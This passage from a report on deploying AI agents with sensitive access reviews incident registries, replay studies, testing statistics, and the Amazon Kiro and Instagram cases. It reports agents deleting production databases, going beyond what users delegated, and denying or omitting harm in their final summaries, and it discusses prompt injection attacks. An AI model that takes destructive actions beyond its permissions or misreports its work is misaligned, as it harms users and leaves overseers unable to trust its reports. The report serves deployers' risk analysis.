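| Change a recovery address | The old address | Privacy, if an intruder has read the messages | Fresh proof of identity and a delay |
| Send private data | Nothing | Control over who has the data | One customer's data, only to the address on file |

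Some functions are worth granting even though their effects can't be fully undone. A bank can lift a mistaken card freeze, but by then a customer may have been unable to pay for a hotel. The bank may reasonably accept that harm because a thief's purchases would often do more.

Read-only access to private data needs more caution than deployers may expect. It prevents the assistant from deleting records or moving money, but if the assistant can read every customer's file and show the contents in a chat, one wrong answer can leak private data, and restoring a backup won't undo the leak. A shop would be safer letting the assistant change the delivery address on one customer's unshipped order than letting it search every customer's orders.

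## What incident records show about which failures recur

No public source gives the rate of each kind of failure, but several collections show which failures people have reported. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these for model features. It has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026.

### How an event gets into the registry

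Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, court filings and researchers' write-ups, and found 602 candidate incidents. They included a candidate only if they could open a source page and quote a passage from it, word for word, that established the event. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such page. The rule keeps out rumours, although a quotation proves only that a source made the claim.

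Several reports often describe the same event. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Kumar and colleagues looked for possible duplicates by comparing links, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. A flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm.

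Records are not weighted by the size of the incident. Under these rules, the Instagram takeovers, which affected up to 20,225 accounts, would count as one record, and so would a deletion that harmed one developer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether repeats of the same failure should count once or many times.

The registry also separates realised harm from weaknesses that researchers only demonstrated. It lists the Replit database deletion as realised harm and EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a demonstrated weakness.

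| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

These percentages mostly reflect how people find out about failures. Researchers try to report a flaw before it hurts anyone, whereas a mistaken deletion usually becomes public because somebody lost data. The breakdown of the 184 records with realised harm is more informative. Almost half of them, 87, are failures with no attacker. However, those 184 also include 43 of the registry's 44 records of physical machines that don't use generative AI.

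### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues concentrate on 336 records in which a generative system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. The records are of published events, so a shop whose assistant handles 20,000 refunds correctly adds nothing to them. The 24% is therefore not the share of agents that cause harm, or the share of their mistakes that do.

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states on its website, "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Realised harm appears in 24% of its 336 records. One independent research site supplied 75 of those records, none with realised harm, and leaving them out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall from 24% to 15% without making any customer safer.

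The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they looked for and how they labelled them. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The researchers had also planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data. Still, they disclose the conflict, link each record to its source, and refuse to rank vendors or estimate risk. They also give the 24% figure less emphasis than a company trying to frighten customers probably would.

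### Harm and autonomy

The share with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy. It is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. This looks like a strong argument for keeping people in the loop, until the records are split by how they became public:

| Source of the record | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
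|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the wild and no-attacker failures | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
| All records with realised harm | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

Neither of the first two rows shows a steady rise. The overall pattern comes mainly from differences in the mix of sources, since researchers' findings supply 76 of the 83 records on assistants but fewer than half of those on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues applied the same mix of sources to every autonomy level in the full registry, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

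The registry doesn't show that autonomy is safe either. Only two of the records on systems that need approval come from actual use, and nobody knows how many systems of each type ran without trouble. An agent that moves money without asking plausibly does more damage than one that waits for approval, but the registry doesn't have enough data to confirm it.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 ways that the interaction between a person and an agent breaks down. An incident could belong to several. All 12 appeared at both low and high autonomy, but 54 of the 60 incidents in which people had no chance to step in involved high autonomy. The PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, is one of them. These counts have the same selection problem as the registry's, but the link to autonomy is easy to understand,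 because when an agent does more between check-ins, more is done before a person can stop it.

### What an attack benchmark leaves out

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check the coverage of InjecAgent, an established test of indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. They found that these cases covered only three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. The cases did not cover consumer chatbots, memory stores and multi-agent systems, among others.

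The "three of twelve" count depends on how one draws the categories, and one of the twelve is "other". The lack of cases without an attacker is more certain, since every InjecAgent case contains planted instructions. A model feature could therefore pass all 1,054 cases and still delete a live database by mistake. This isn't a flaw in a test designed for injection, but deployers shouldn't treat a good score as evidence of general safety.

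None of the 185 earlier papers on coding tools that Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed covered destructive operations or agents getting around access restrictions, two of the three most common failures in the incident reports they studied. Six of the papers covered made-up software packages, which appeared in only one incident.

### Replaying the incidents

Labels can't show whether the cause named in a report produced the harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tried to test whether it did by rebuilding incidents. They started with 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026, corrected 76 of them against more detailed sources, and found two that those sources contradicted. In one, an AI agent had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

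The analysis covers 199 incidents in which an agent's decision led to the outcome. Of the 72 that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injection. A deployer who plans defences from published demonstrations will therefore prepare for a threat that has caused little of the reported harm so far. Prompt injection still deserves attention, because attackers may catch up with researchers and a successful data theft may leave no visible trace.

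For each replay, the researchers built two simulations that differed mainly in whether they included the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit case, running the software's tests wiped the live database in one version and used a temporary database in the other. Across 108 replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This comparison is much better evidence of what caused a failure than a label assigned to the incident.

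The rates don't carry over to products. When the researchers ran two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, on ten of the replications, each caused harm in only one. The headline result is that 89% of the 108 replications reproduced the harm, but the five models did so in only 57. The other 39 successes came from older or weaker models, or after the researchers adjusted the simulation.

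The replays help explain why ordinary requests go wrong. The researchers worked back from 208 harmful sessions and identified a cause in 118. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, while restating a rule left most of the harm in place.

### Where the classifications agree

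The two remaining collections are smaller. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI model evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) assigns 62 incidents to four layers of control, from the individual agent up to company operations.

| Collection | What it includes | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 disclosed events, with or without harm | Responsible disclosure (199) |
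| Wang, Alam and colleagues | 199 incidents that an agent's decision caused | Following untrusted instructions (82) |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 failures between people and agents, including chatbots and voice assistants | Going beyond what the user delegated (261) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 failures in ordinary use of coding tools | Breaking an explicit constraint (221) |
| METR | 44 deliberate departures from the user's intentions | Overreach combined with deception (25) |
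| *The CASE Framework* | 62 failures of agents that plan and use tools | Control of the individual agent (52) |

The six collections overlap, so their findings aren't independent. But several of them have a major category, under different names, for agents exceeding what someone asked or allowed. Among the 72 harmful incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a major step without the confirmation or limit a human process would require (21). Data was lost in 32 of those 72 incidents and in 170 of the 547 in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection.

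False reports by agents, such as the unsupported claims that Al Hasan and Biswas counted, recur in the replays. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message. A deployer therefore has good reason to check the records an agent changed instead of relying on its summary.

### Where the answer depends on the classifier

The share of harm that happens without an attacker varies widely between collections. Of the registry's 81 harmful actions by generative systems, 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 62 of 72 (86%) in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection. Much of the difference is probably because the registry counts misuse by criminals who run their own agents, which Wang, Alam and colleagues exclude. Their rule is more relevant to a shop considering a refund assistant, because misuse of a criminal's private agent is little evidence of how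 the shop's feature will fail.

How incidents are grouped also affects the results of the replays. For all five models, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection. Malicious add-ons caused more harm than either. If malicious add-ons and prompt injection are counted together as attacks, attacks caused more harm than incidents without an attacker for three of the five models.

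Violated instructions are the largest category for Al Hasan and Biswas, at 40% of incidents, but account for only 8 of the 199 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues classified. Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels per incident, whereas Wang, Alam and colleagues chose the one cause closest to the agent's decision. Under the single-cause method, an agent that ignores a code freeze and deletes the wrong database may therefore count only as having hit the wrong target. Even under the same rules, another model that relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the original labels chose a different root cause for 17 of them.

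*The CASE Framework* puts 84% of incidents in the layer that controls the individual agent, largely because it assigns each incident to the first layer that could have stopped it. If one counts every layer involved, human supervision appears in 69% of incidents and company operations in 79%. A manager who saw only the 84% figure might spend the whole budget on guardrails for the model.

### What the records leave out

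Customer-facing features account for 5 of Wang, Alam and colleagues' 199 incidents, and coding agents account for 67. Customers rarely know that a model caused their problem, so these counts are weak evidence of which is safer.

The registry also lacks the details a deployer most needs. Its field for the tools an agent could use is blank in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the source has no information on whether a safeguard worked. So nobody can use the registry to count how often excessive agency contributed to harm, or how often a hard check prevented harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

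Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. In August 2026 more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework under which members would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). That would help investigators find causes, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many requests went well.

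The shop can measure its own error rate. Suppose staff review a random 1,000 of its 20,000 monthly refund requests and find five wrong payments. The estimated error rate is 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 1.2%, or roughly 40 to 240 wrong refunds a month. This estimate leaves out refunds to customers who lied convincingly, because the review will miss them.

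## What organisations know when they grant access

A shop can measure an assistant's error rate on real refunds only after the assistant starts paying them. Managers deciding whether to allow this have to rely on tests, demonstrations and whatever the suppliers of the model and the software have told them.

### From answering questions to paying refunds

Access can grow through steps that each look small. Suppose the shop starts with a pilot in which the assistant answers questions from the help pages. It does this well, but many conversations end with it telling the customer to wait for an employee to pay the refund. A manager asks why the assistant can't do that itself. The shop's staff already use a refund function, so a developer connects the assistant to it in an afternoon. The product team then shows the assistant handling ten refund requests correctly, and the managers approve the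 launch.

The shop wrote that refund function for trained employees, and some of its safeguards were never in the code. Employees looked at the photograph, noticed when a name didn't match, and asked a supervisor about anything over $200. A model given access to the function doesn't get those habits with it. The function itself may accept any amount, because nobody expected a caller who didn't know the limit.

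The pilot also provides little evidence about how the assistant would handle refunds, because explaining the returns policy, even 5,000 times, does not require it to choose an order number or an amount.

### Who knows what

By the time of the launch, several groups each know something important about the assistant:

| Group | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model did in general tests of ability and resistance to attack | Which functions the shop has connected, and under which login |
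| Platform vendor | How its connectors work and what they allow by default | The shop's refund rules and who can write in its records |
| Product team | What customers ask for and what a good answer looks like | How often the model fails on rare or hostile requests |
| Security team | Which systems the service account can reach | Which tool calls the model will propose |

All four groups can do their own jobs well without anybody testing this version of the model together with the shop's prompt, refund function and login, as it reads messages from real customers and notes from couriers. The model maker can't test this combination without access to the shop's systems. The shop can, but its product team may try only polite requests, and its security team may review the login as it would for any other software.

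*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap in HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the businesses can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. It argues that evaluations should therefore cover the tools an agent actually uses, because a buyer who sees only the model's test results may feel safer than they should.

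Their index covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card (a document describing a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. The business platforms disclosed the least, with no public information for 66% of the safety questions, compared with 44% for chat products.

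Buyers can get compliance certificates much more easily. The researchers found documented compliance standards for all but 5 of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2, an audit standard for how a company protects its customers' data. This audit can reassure the shop that HubSpot looks after its servers, but it doesn't measure how often an agent refunds the wrong person. HubSpot also had an outside company try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

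The index relies on public information, so a blank may mean that a company tested its agent and kept the results private. Only four of the companies sent substantive comments on their entries. A large customer may be able to see more under a confidentiality agreement, but a small shop probably has to decide with roughly the information in the index.

### How teams test the agents they deploy

The most detailed evidence on deployers comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users.

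Many of these systems rely on people to intervene or check their output. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent runs before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% relied on people to check its output and 52% used a language model as a judge. Pan and colleagues call human checking the primary method, though respondents could choose more than one.

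Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers). They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons of two versions on live users. These methods work well for checking whether people like an assistant's answers, but when the assistant can issue refunds, they let a customer discover a failure before the team does. Feedback can also arrive late. One team building an insurance agent learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

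In the interviews, teams also described many precautions. They said they released agents to their own employees first, where mistakes did less harm and experts were nearby. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. One team's agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the production system. Another team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow people had set out in advance. Agents facing customers tended to have the tightest limits, including mandatory approval at critical points.

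These precautions are sensible, but some of them protect sensitive functions less than a reader might infer from the numbers. The refund at the start of this report took two tool calls, so a ten-step limit wouldn't have stopped it. Releasing an assistant internally exposes ordinary mistakes, but few employees will attack it as hard as a stranger who wants money. The interviewed teams also put output quality ahead of security, and expected restrictions such as read-only access to keep the agent secure. That is reasonable for an agent that can only read public documents, but 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

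The sample probably favours careful teams. Companies had to agree to an interview, many survey respondents came through the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. A project that a company had withdrawn after an embarrassing failure would not be among the 86. Only 31 people described their evaluation methods, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share behind the 74% could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

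A broader survey by Deloitte suggests that many companies have less in place. Of the 3,235 business and technology leaders surveyed in 24 countries, 21% said their organisations had a mature governance model for AI agents. According to Deloitte, the others lack safeguards such as clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, live monitoring, and records of everything an agent did. Of all respondents, 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027.

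All the respondents were directly involved in their companies' AI programmes, so they had some reason to make those programmes look good. A leader may also know that a policy exists without knowing what a particular service account can do. But "mature" is a demanding standard, and a company without company-wide governance may still run one well-protected refund assistant. Deloitte also sells advice on this subject. The survey is decent evidence that most people running these programmes consider their own controls unfinished, but it can't show that the other 79% have unsafe agents or that the 21% have safe ones.

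### What a clean test proves

Suppose the shop does more than most of the interviewed teams and runs 1,000 test conversations before launch, with no failures. If the assistant fails with probability p in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

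(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If the true failure rate were above this bound, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one failure.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | up to 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | up to 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 300 |
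| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | up to 1 |

The ten successful refunds in the product team's demonstration are therefore consistent with an assistant that fails a quarter of the time. A thousand trials without a failure are much better evidence, but a service with 100,000 conversations a day could still have 300 failures daily. The true failure rate may also be far lower, or even zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

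The bound is higher if the shop misses some failures, because a test conversation counts as clean whenever nobody notices a problem. People who review agents' work miss many problems. If the shop's reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, 1,000 apparently clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, or 600 failures a day.

Repeating the same few requests also weakens the test. Suppose the shop produced the 1,000 conversations by running 50 scenarios 20 times each. Repetition helps find failures that occur at random within a scenario, which was the purpose of pass^k in *τ-bench*. But if the assistant always gets certain kinds of request wrong, the shop has sampled only 50 kinds. Even if it finds no failures among them, the assistant could still fail every time on about 6% of all kinds of request.

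None of these bounds holds against attackers. The bounds are valid only if future conversations resemble the tested ones, and an attacker looks for conversations that don't. If only one honest customer in a million would use a phrasing that gets past the refund rules, a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

The missing address check in Meta's recovery tool shows how much a test with honest users can miss. If someone had tested the tool with 1,000 account owners who typed their usual address, every result would have been correct. If a few owners had asked for the link at a new address, it would have arrived, and the tester might have recorded that as a success too. The missing check would have been obvious only to a tester who tried to get into somebody else's account.

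A test result also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Model makers often replace their models, and a model that is better on average can still handle a particular shop's requests worse. Pan and colleagues found that new models could break workflows that teams had built around older ones, so some teams kept the old model alongside the new one. Changing the prompt, connecting another function or adding a new source of text can also break workflows. The shop should therefore be able to repeat its tests automatically, and should keep using the version it tested until the new one has passed.

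Before granting access, the shop can also have the assistant propose refunds on real requests while employees keep making the decisions. If the assistant made no wrong proposals in a month of 20,000 requests, the upper bound would fall to 0.015%, or three wrong refunds a month. Employees should decide before they see the proposal, because otherwise they may just agree with it. This trial avoids the problem of invented test cases, but it shows little about attackers, who have no reason to target an assistant that can't yet issue refunds.

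### Normalisation of deviance

After launch, a deployer learns from experience, and a long run without trouble can make it overconfident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how this happens in an organisation in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rubber seals called O-rings failed to close a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. They made repairs, shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. All seven crew members died.

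Vaughan expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. After studying the records, Vaughan concluded that their actions had been "completely consistent with NASA rules", according to an interview reported in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996). Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept a danger that would have been obvious to outsiders. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

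Vaughan, in *System Effects*, gives several reasons why the warnings didn't stop the flights. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without any. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Others became routine, so repeated damage seemed to show that the shuttle was working as expected. Schedules and budgets also favoured carrying on unless a danger was clear. NASA did stop flights for faults it recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct.

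Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure hides how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. Senior officials knew about the O-rings but depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for funding and couldn't run independent tests.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a failure before the Challenger disaster. By the same arithmetic as for the refund assistant, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, even if conditions were the same on every flight. Challenger's last launch was also much colder than the engineers considered safe, so the earlier flights were even weaker evidence that it would succeed.

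The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red. Rehberger argues that companies treat unreliable output as reliable and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Temporary shortcuts become normal practice, especially when companies compete to automate first. Rehberger thinks this leads to accidents as well as attacks, since a company that no longer checks the model's output will miss both.

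Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended the essay and raised the related worry that people may not care about prompt injection until it causes serious economic harm. The incident records partly support this, since researchers have demonstrated many such attacks but few of these attacks have harmed anyone. A deployer who has read about them for two years without suffering one has had time to get used to ignoring the warning.

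The comparison is imperfect because NASA's engineers inspected the boosters after each flight and could see the damage, while a shop whose assistant pays a wrong refund may see only a normal payment in its log. People can't get used to a warning they never received, so some failures that look like normalisation may just be ignorance. NASA also had detailed rules and a formal review before every launch, while many deployers are still working out what their rules should be.

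### Testing the comparison on Amazon

Amazon's use of AI coding tools is one of the few cases with public evidence of repeated warnings inside a company. The tools were for engineers, not customers, but they could change systems that customers used.

In mid-December 2025, a system that lets Amazon Web Services customers explore their costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving one of Amazon's AI tools.

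In March 2026, Amazon's shopping business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting.

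Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune that the meeting was a regular one, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineering team's mistake caused that incident, which Amazon's systems allowed to spread too far. According to Tech Brew (2026), Amazon also disputed reports that senior engineers would now have to approve junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

Some of this resembles Vaughan's account. If the employees are right, Amazon had at least one warning before the December outage, and engineers still let an agent make a destructive change without stepping in. But normalisation also requires that people considered the warning and decided the risk was acceptable, and no public record shows what Amazon's engineers concluded after the first disruption. The briefing note is evidence against normalisation, because whoever wrote it described the outages as a trend and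 the safeguards as incomplete. People who had come to regard the failures as normal would have had little reason to write that.

It is unclear why the reference was deleted. Someone may have removed it to avoid embarrassment, which would be ordinary concealment and not what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, or the company may have found that AI wasn't to blame and corrected a mistake. On the available evidence, Amazon gave agents broad access before it had suitable safeguards, and even its own explanation partly supports this, but the evidence doesn't prove that the company had grown used to the danger.

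Meta's recovery tool fits the comparison less well. Nothing public shows that Meta knew about the missing address check before 31 May, so its staff had no warning to get used to.

A deployer can guard against normalisation by deciding in advance what would make it withdraw access. The shop could commit in writing to switching off automatic refunds if a weekly sample of 1,000 contains more than ten wrong payments, and put someone outside the product team in charge of that decision. If reviewers then find fourteen, a manager who wants to keep the refunds running has to argue for changing the limit.

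## How deployment speed relates to understanding

People often blame failures like the Instagram takeovers on pressure to ship. Meta had been cutting thousands of jobs while pledging up to $145 billion for AI infrastructure. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* raised the concern that the company was automating critical functions before the technology could handle them safely.

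That explanation runs together three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies release AI features before reviewing them | Dated records of reviews and releases from a representative sample of companies |
| Companies that move faster understand their systems less | A test of what teams know about their own features, at fast and slow companies |
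| Haste causes failures | Failure rates for similar features released at different speeds, or records of someone skipping a check to meet a deadline |

A company can skip a review and be lucky. A company that spends two years on a feature can still misread its own permissions.

### Whether companies review before release

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% did a one-time assessment, and roughly a third had no process.

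The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on responses from 321 people in September and October 2024, and the newer edition drew on 804 people in 92 countries about a year later. Chance is a poor explanation for the 27-point rise, which would have a margin of error of about 6 points if the samples were random. However, they weren't random, and at least 483 of the 804 can't have taken part the year before, so some of the rise may come from who answered. The newer respondents include 316 heads of information security, who may work at organisations that review more than most.

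Even so, a rise this large is hard to reconcile with the simple account that companies rush more and check less every year. The number of unreviewed tools in use may still have grown. If 100 companies deploy AI and 37% review it, 63 skip the review. If 200 deploy it the next year and 64% review it, 72 skip the review.

The survey question also doesn't cover what the review examined or whether it could stop a launch. A company could truthfully answer yes if its reviewers read a chatbot's replies for an hour and never checked which login it used. According to an interview in the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an employee at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business had pointed out that a new customer database didn't support multi-factor authentication, but this "still didn't stop us adopting it". The database wasn't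 an AI tool, but a company can also launch an AI tool despite a problem raised in review.

In the British survey, 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025 had practices for managing its security risks, a much lower figure than the World Economic Forum's. Another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The figure is lower partly because some of these businesses hadn't adopted AI yet. But even if every business with such practices was already using AI, they would make up only about 35% of the users.

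DSIT's survey represents British businesses in general, most of which are very small, so its figure is the better guide to ordinary companies. The World Economic Forum surveyed executives and security leaders, and its figure is probably closer to what large companies do. Neither survey separates AI tools that draft letters from those that pay refunds, so neither shows how often companies review features with access to sensitive functions.

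### Whether faster companies understand less

The most relevant survey for this claim comes from Georgian, an investment firm, which questioned 252 technical decision makers at business software companies in March and April 2026. Georgian's *The Governance Gap* (2026) sorts companies by how far they have got with AI, from "crawlers" to "runners", and reports how many respondents thought adoption had moved ahead of their security:

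| Stage of adoption | Said AI adoption was ahead of security |
|---|---|
| Crawler (least advanced) | 65% |
| Walker | 45% |
| Jogger | 52% |
| Runner (most advanced) | 67% |
| All respondents | 55% |

Runners, the most advanced adopters, were the most likely to say that adoption had outpaced security. This could mean that speed left them with a poor grasp of their systems, or that experience made them better at seeing gaps. A team that has run an assistant for a year and read its logs knows about problems that a newer team hasn't encountered. Runners were also the most likely to consider security early in development (73%, compared with 56% of walkers), which doesn't suggest that they cared less about it. Georgian describes them as the most aware of the lag.

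The crawlers fit neither explanation well. They have done the least with AI, yet almost as many of them as of the runners said AI was ahead of their security. If the four groups were about equal in size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between runners and crawlers is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between runners and walkers is probably real.

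The more basic problem is that the survey measures neither deployment speed nor understanding. An organization already running these features may have started early and moved slowly, and a manager who says that security is behind may know exactly what is missing.

A researcher could test the claim directly with fairly little effort. Each team would write down, from memory, every function its assistant can call, the login behind each one and the most damage a single wrong call could do, and the researcher would compare the answers with the live settings. If teams that launched within a month made more mistakes than teams that took six months, that would be good evidence for the claim. The test would also be useful to the teams. PocketOS might have learned from it that a token for managing web domains could delete the production database.

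Georgian's incident figures can't show whether deploying quickly causes failures. Of the respondents, 55% reported at least one AI incident in the past year, including 40% who had seen a made-up answer lead to a business error and 17% who had a data leak. Georgian suggests that adding security late may be linked to these incidents, but to show this, it would need to compare companies that added security late with those that added it early. Georgian also warns on its chart against interpreting the incidents as an effect of companies' safeguards.

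### Three cases with dates

For particular failures, the dates are more informative than surveys. Two of the best-documented cases are Meta's recovery tool and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent:

| | Instagram recovery tool | Kiro at Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 4 December 2025, as a test on Facebook | July 2025 |
| Access | By 19 March 2026, for selected locked-out users | Engineers could let it act with their own permissions |
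| First known harm | 17 April 2026, by Meta's account | Mid-December 2025 |
| Discovery | 31 May 2026 | Probably at once, because a service went down |
| Response | Disabled the tool that day | Required peer review for production access |

In December, Meta called the assistant new technology and was still "exploring" whether to bring it to its other apps. The assistant began helping people locked out of Instagram at most 105 days later. According to Meta's dates, the takeovers started 29 days after that. They started sooner if the Telegram messages that 404 Media reviewed are accurate.

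This looks hurried, but Meta's letter doesn't give the age of the faulty code. Haste is a good explanation for the bug if an engineer rushed to write the code for the new tool. If the code had already been in Instagram's recovery system for years, the mistake was connecting a new tool without first trying to abuse it.

One hostile tester could have found the missing address check in an afternoon, but a longer pilot with honest users probably wouldn't have exposed it. Meta therefore needed a hostile test more than it needed extra time. Haste could still matter indirectly, because an overstretched team is more likely to skip such a test.

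There is some evidence that Meta's teams were stretched or focused on other work. Isaac and Tan report that Mark Zuckerberg has said the company's future depends on becoming AI-first quickly. Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms* quotes the technology analyst Gergely Orosz, who blamed a lack of incentives for security at Instagram and said that some of its trust and safety staff had reportedly moved to AI projects. Orosz was commenting as an outsider and didn't link those moves to the recovery tool.

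According to Tangermann, The Information reported in March that an in-house Meta agent had exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation. That was a different fault, and nothing public connects the two. But it was a reason to check more carefully what any agent could access, and Meta widened the assistant's release that same month.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon managers set a goal of 80% weekly use for the company's AI tool Kiro and tracked adoption closely. The 13-hour outage in December came about five months after Kiro's launch. The goal was a reason to use Kiro, but not to let it change a production system alone, since an engineer could meet the goal by having Kiro write tests.

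The problem was access. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Amazon replied that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If the engineer did have excess permissions, somebody could have found them by reading the settings for the engineer's role, without running Kiro.

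A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Stack. Amazon's response suggests that this was more than hindsight. The company began requiring peer review for production access, a rule it could have introduced in July without waiting for an outage.

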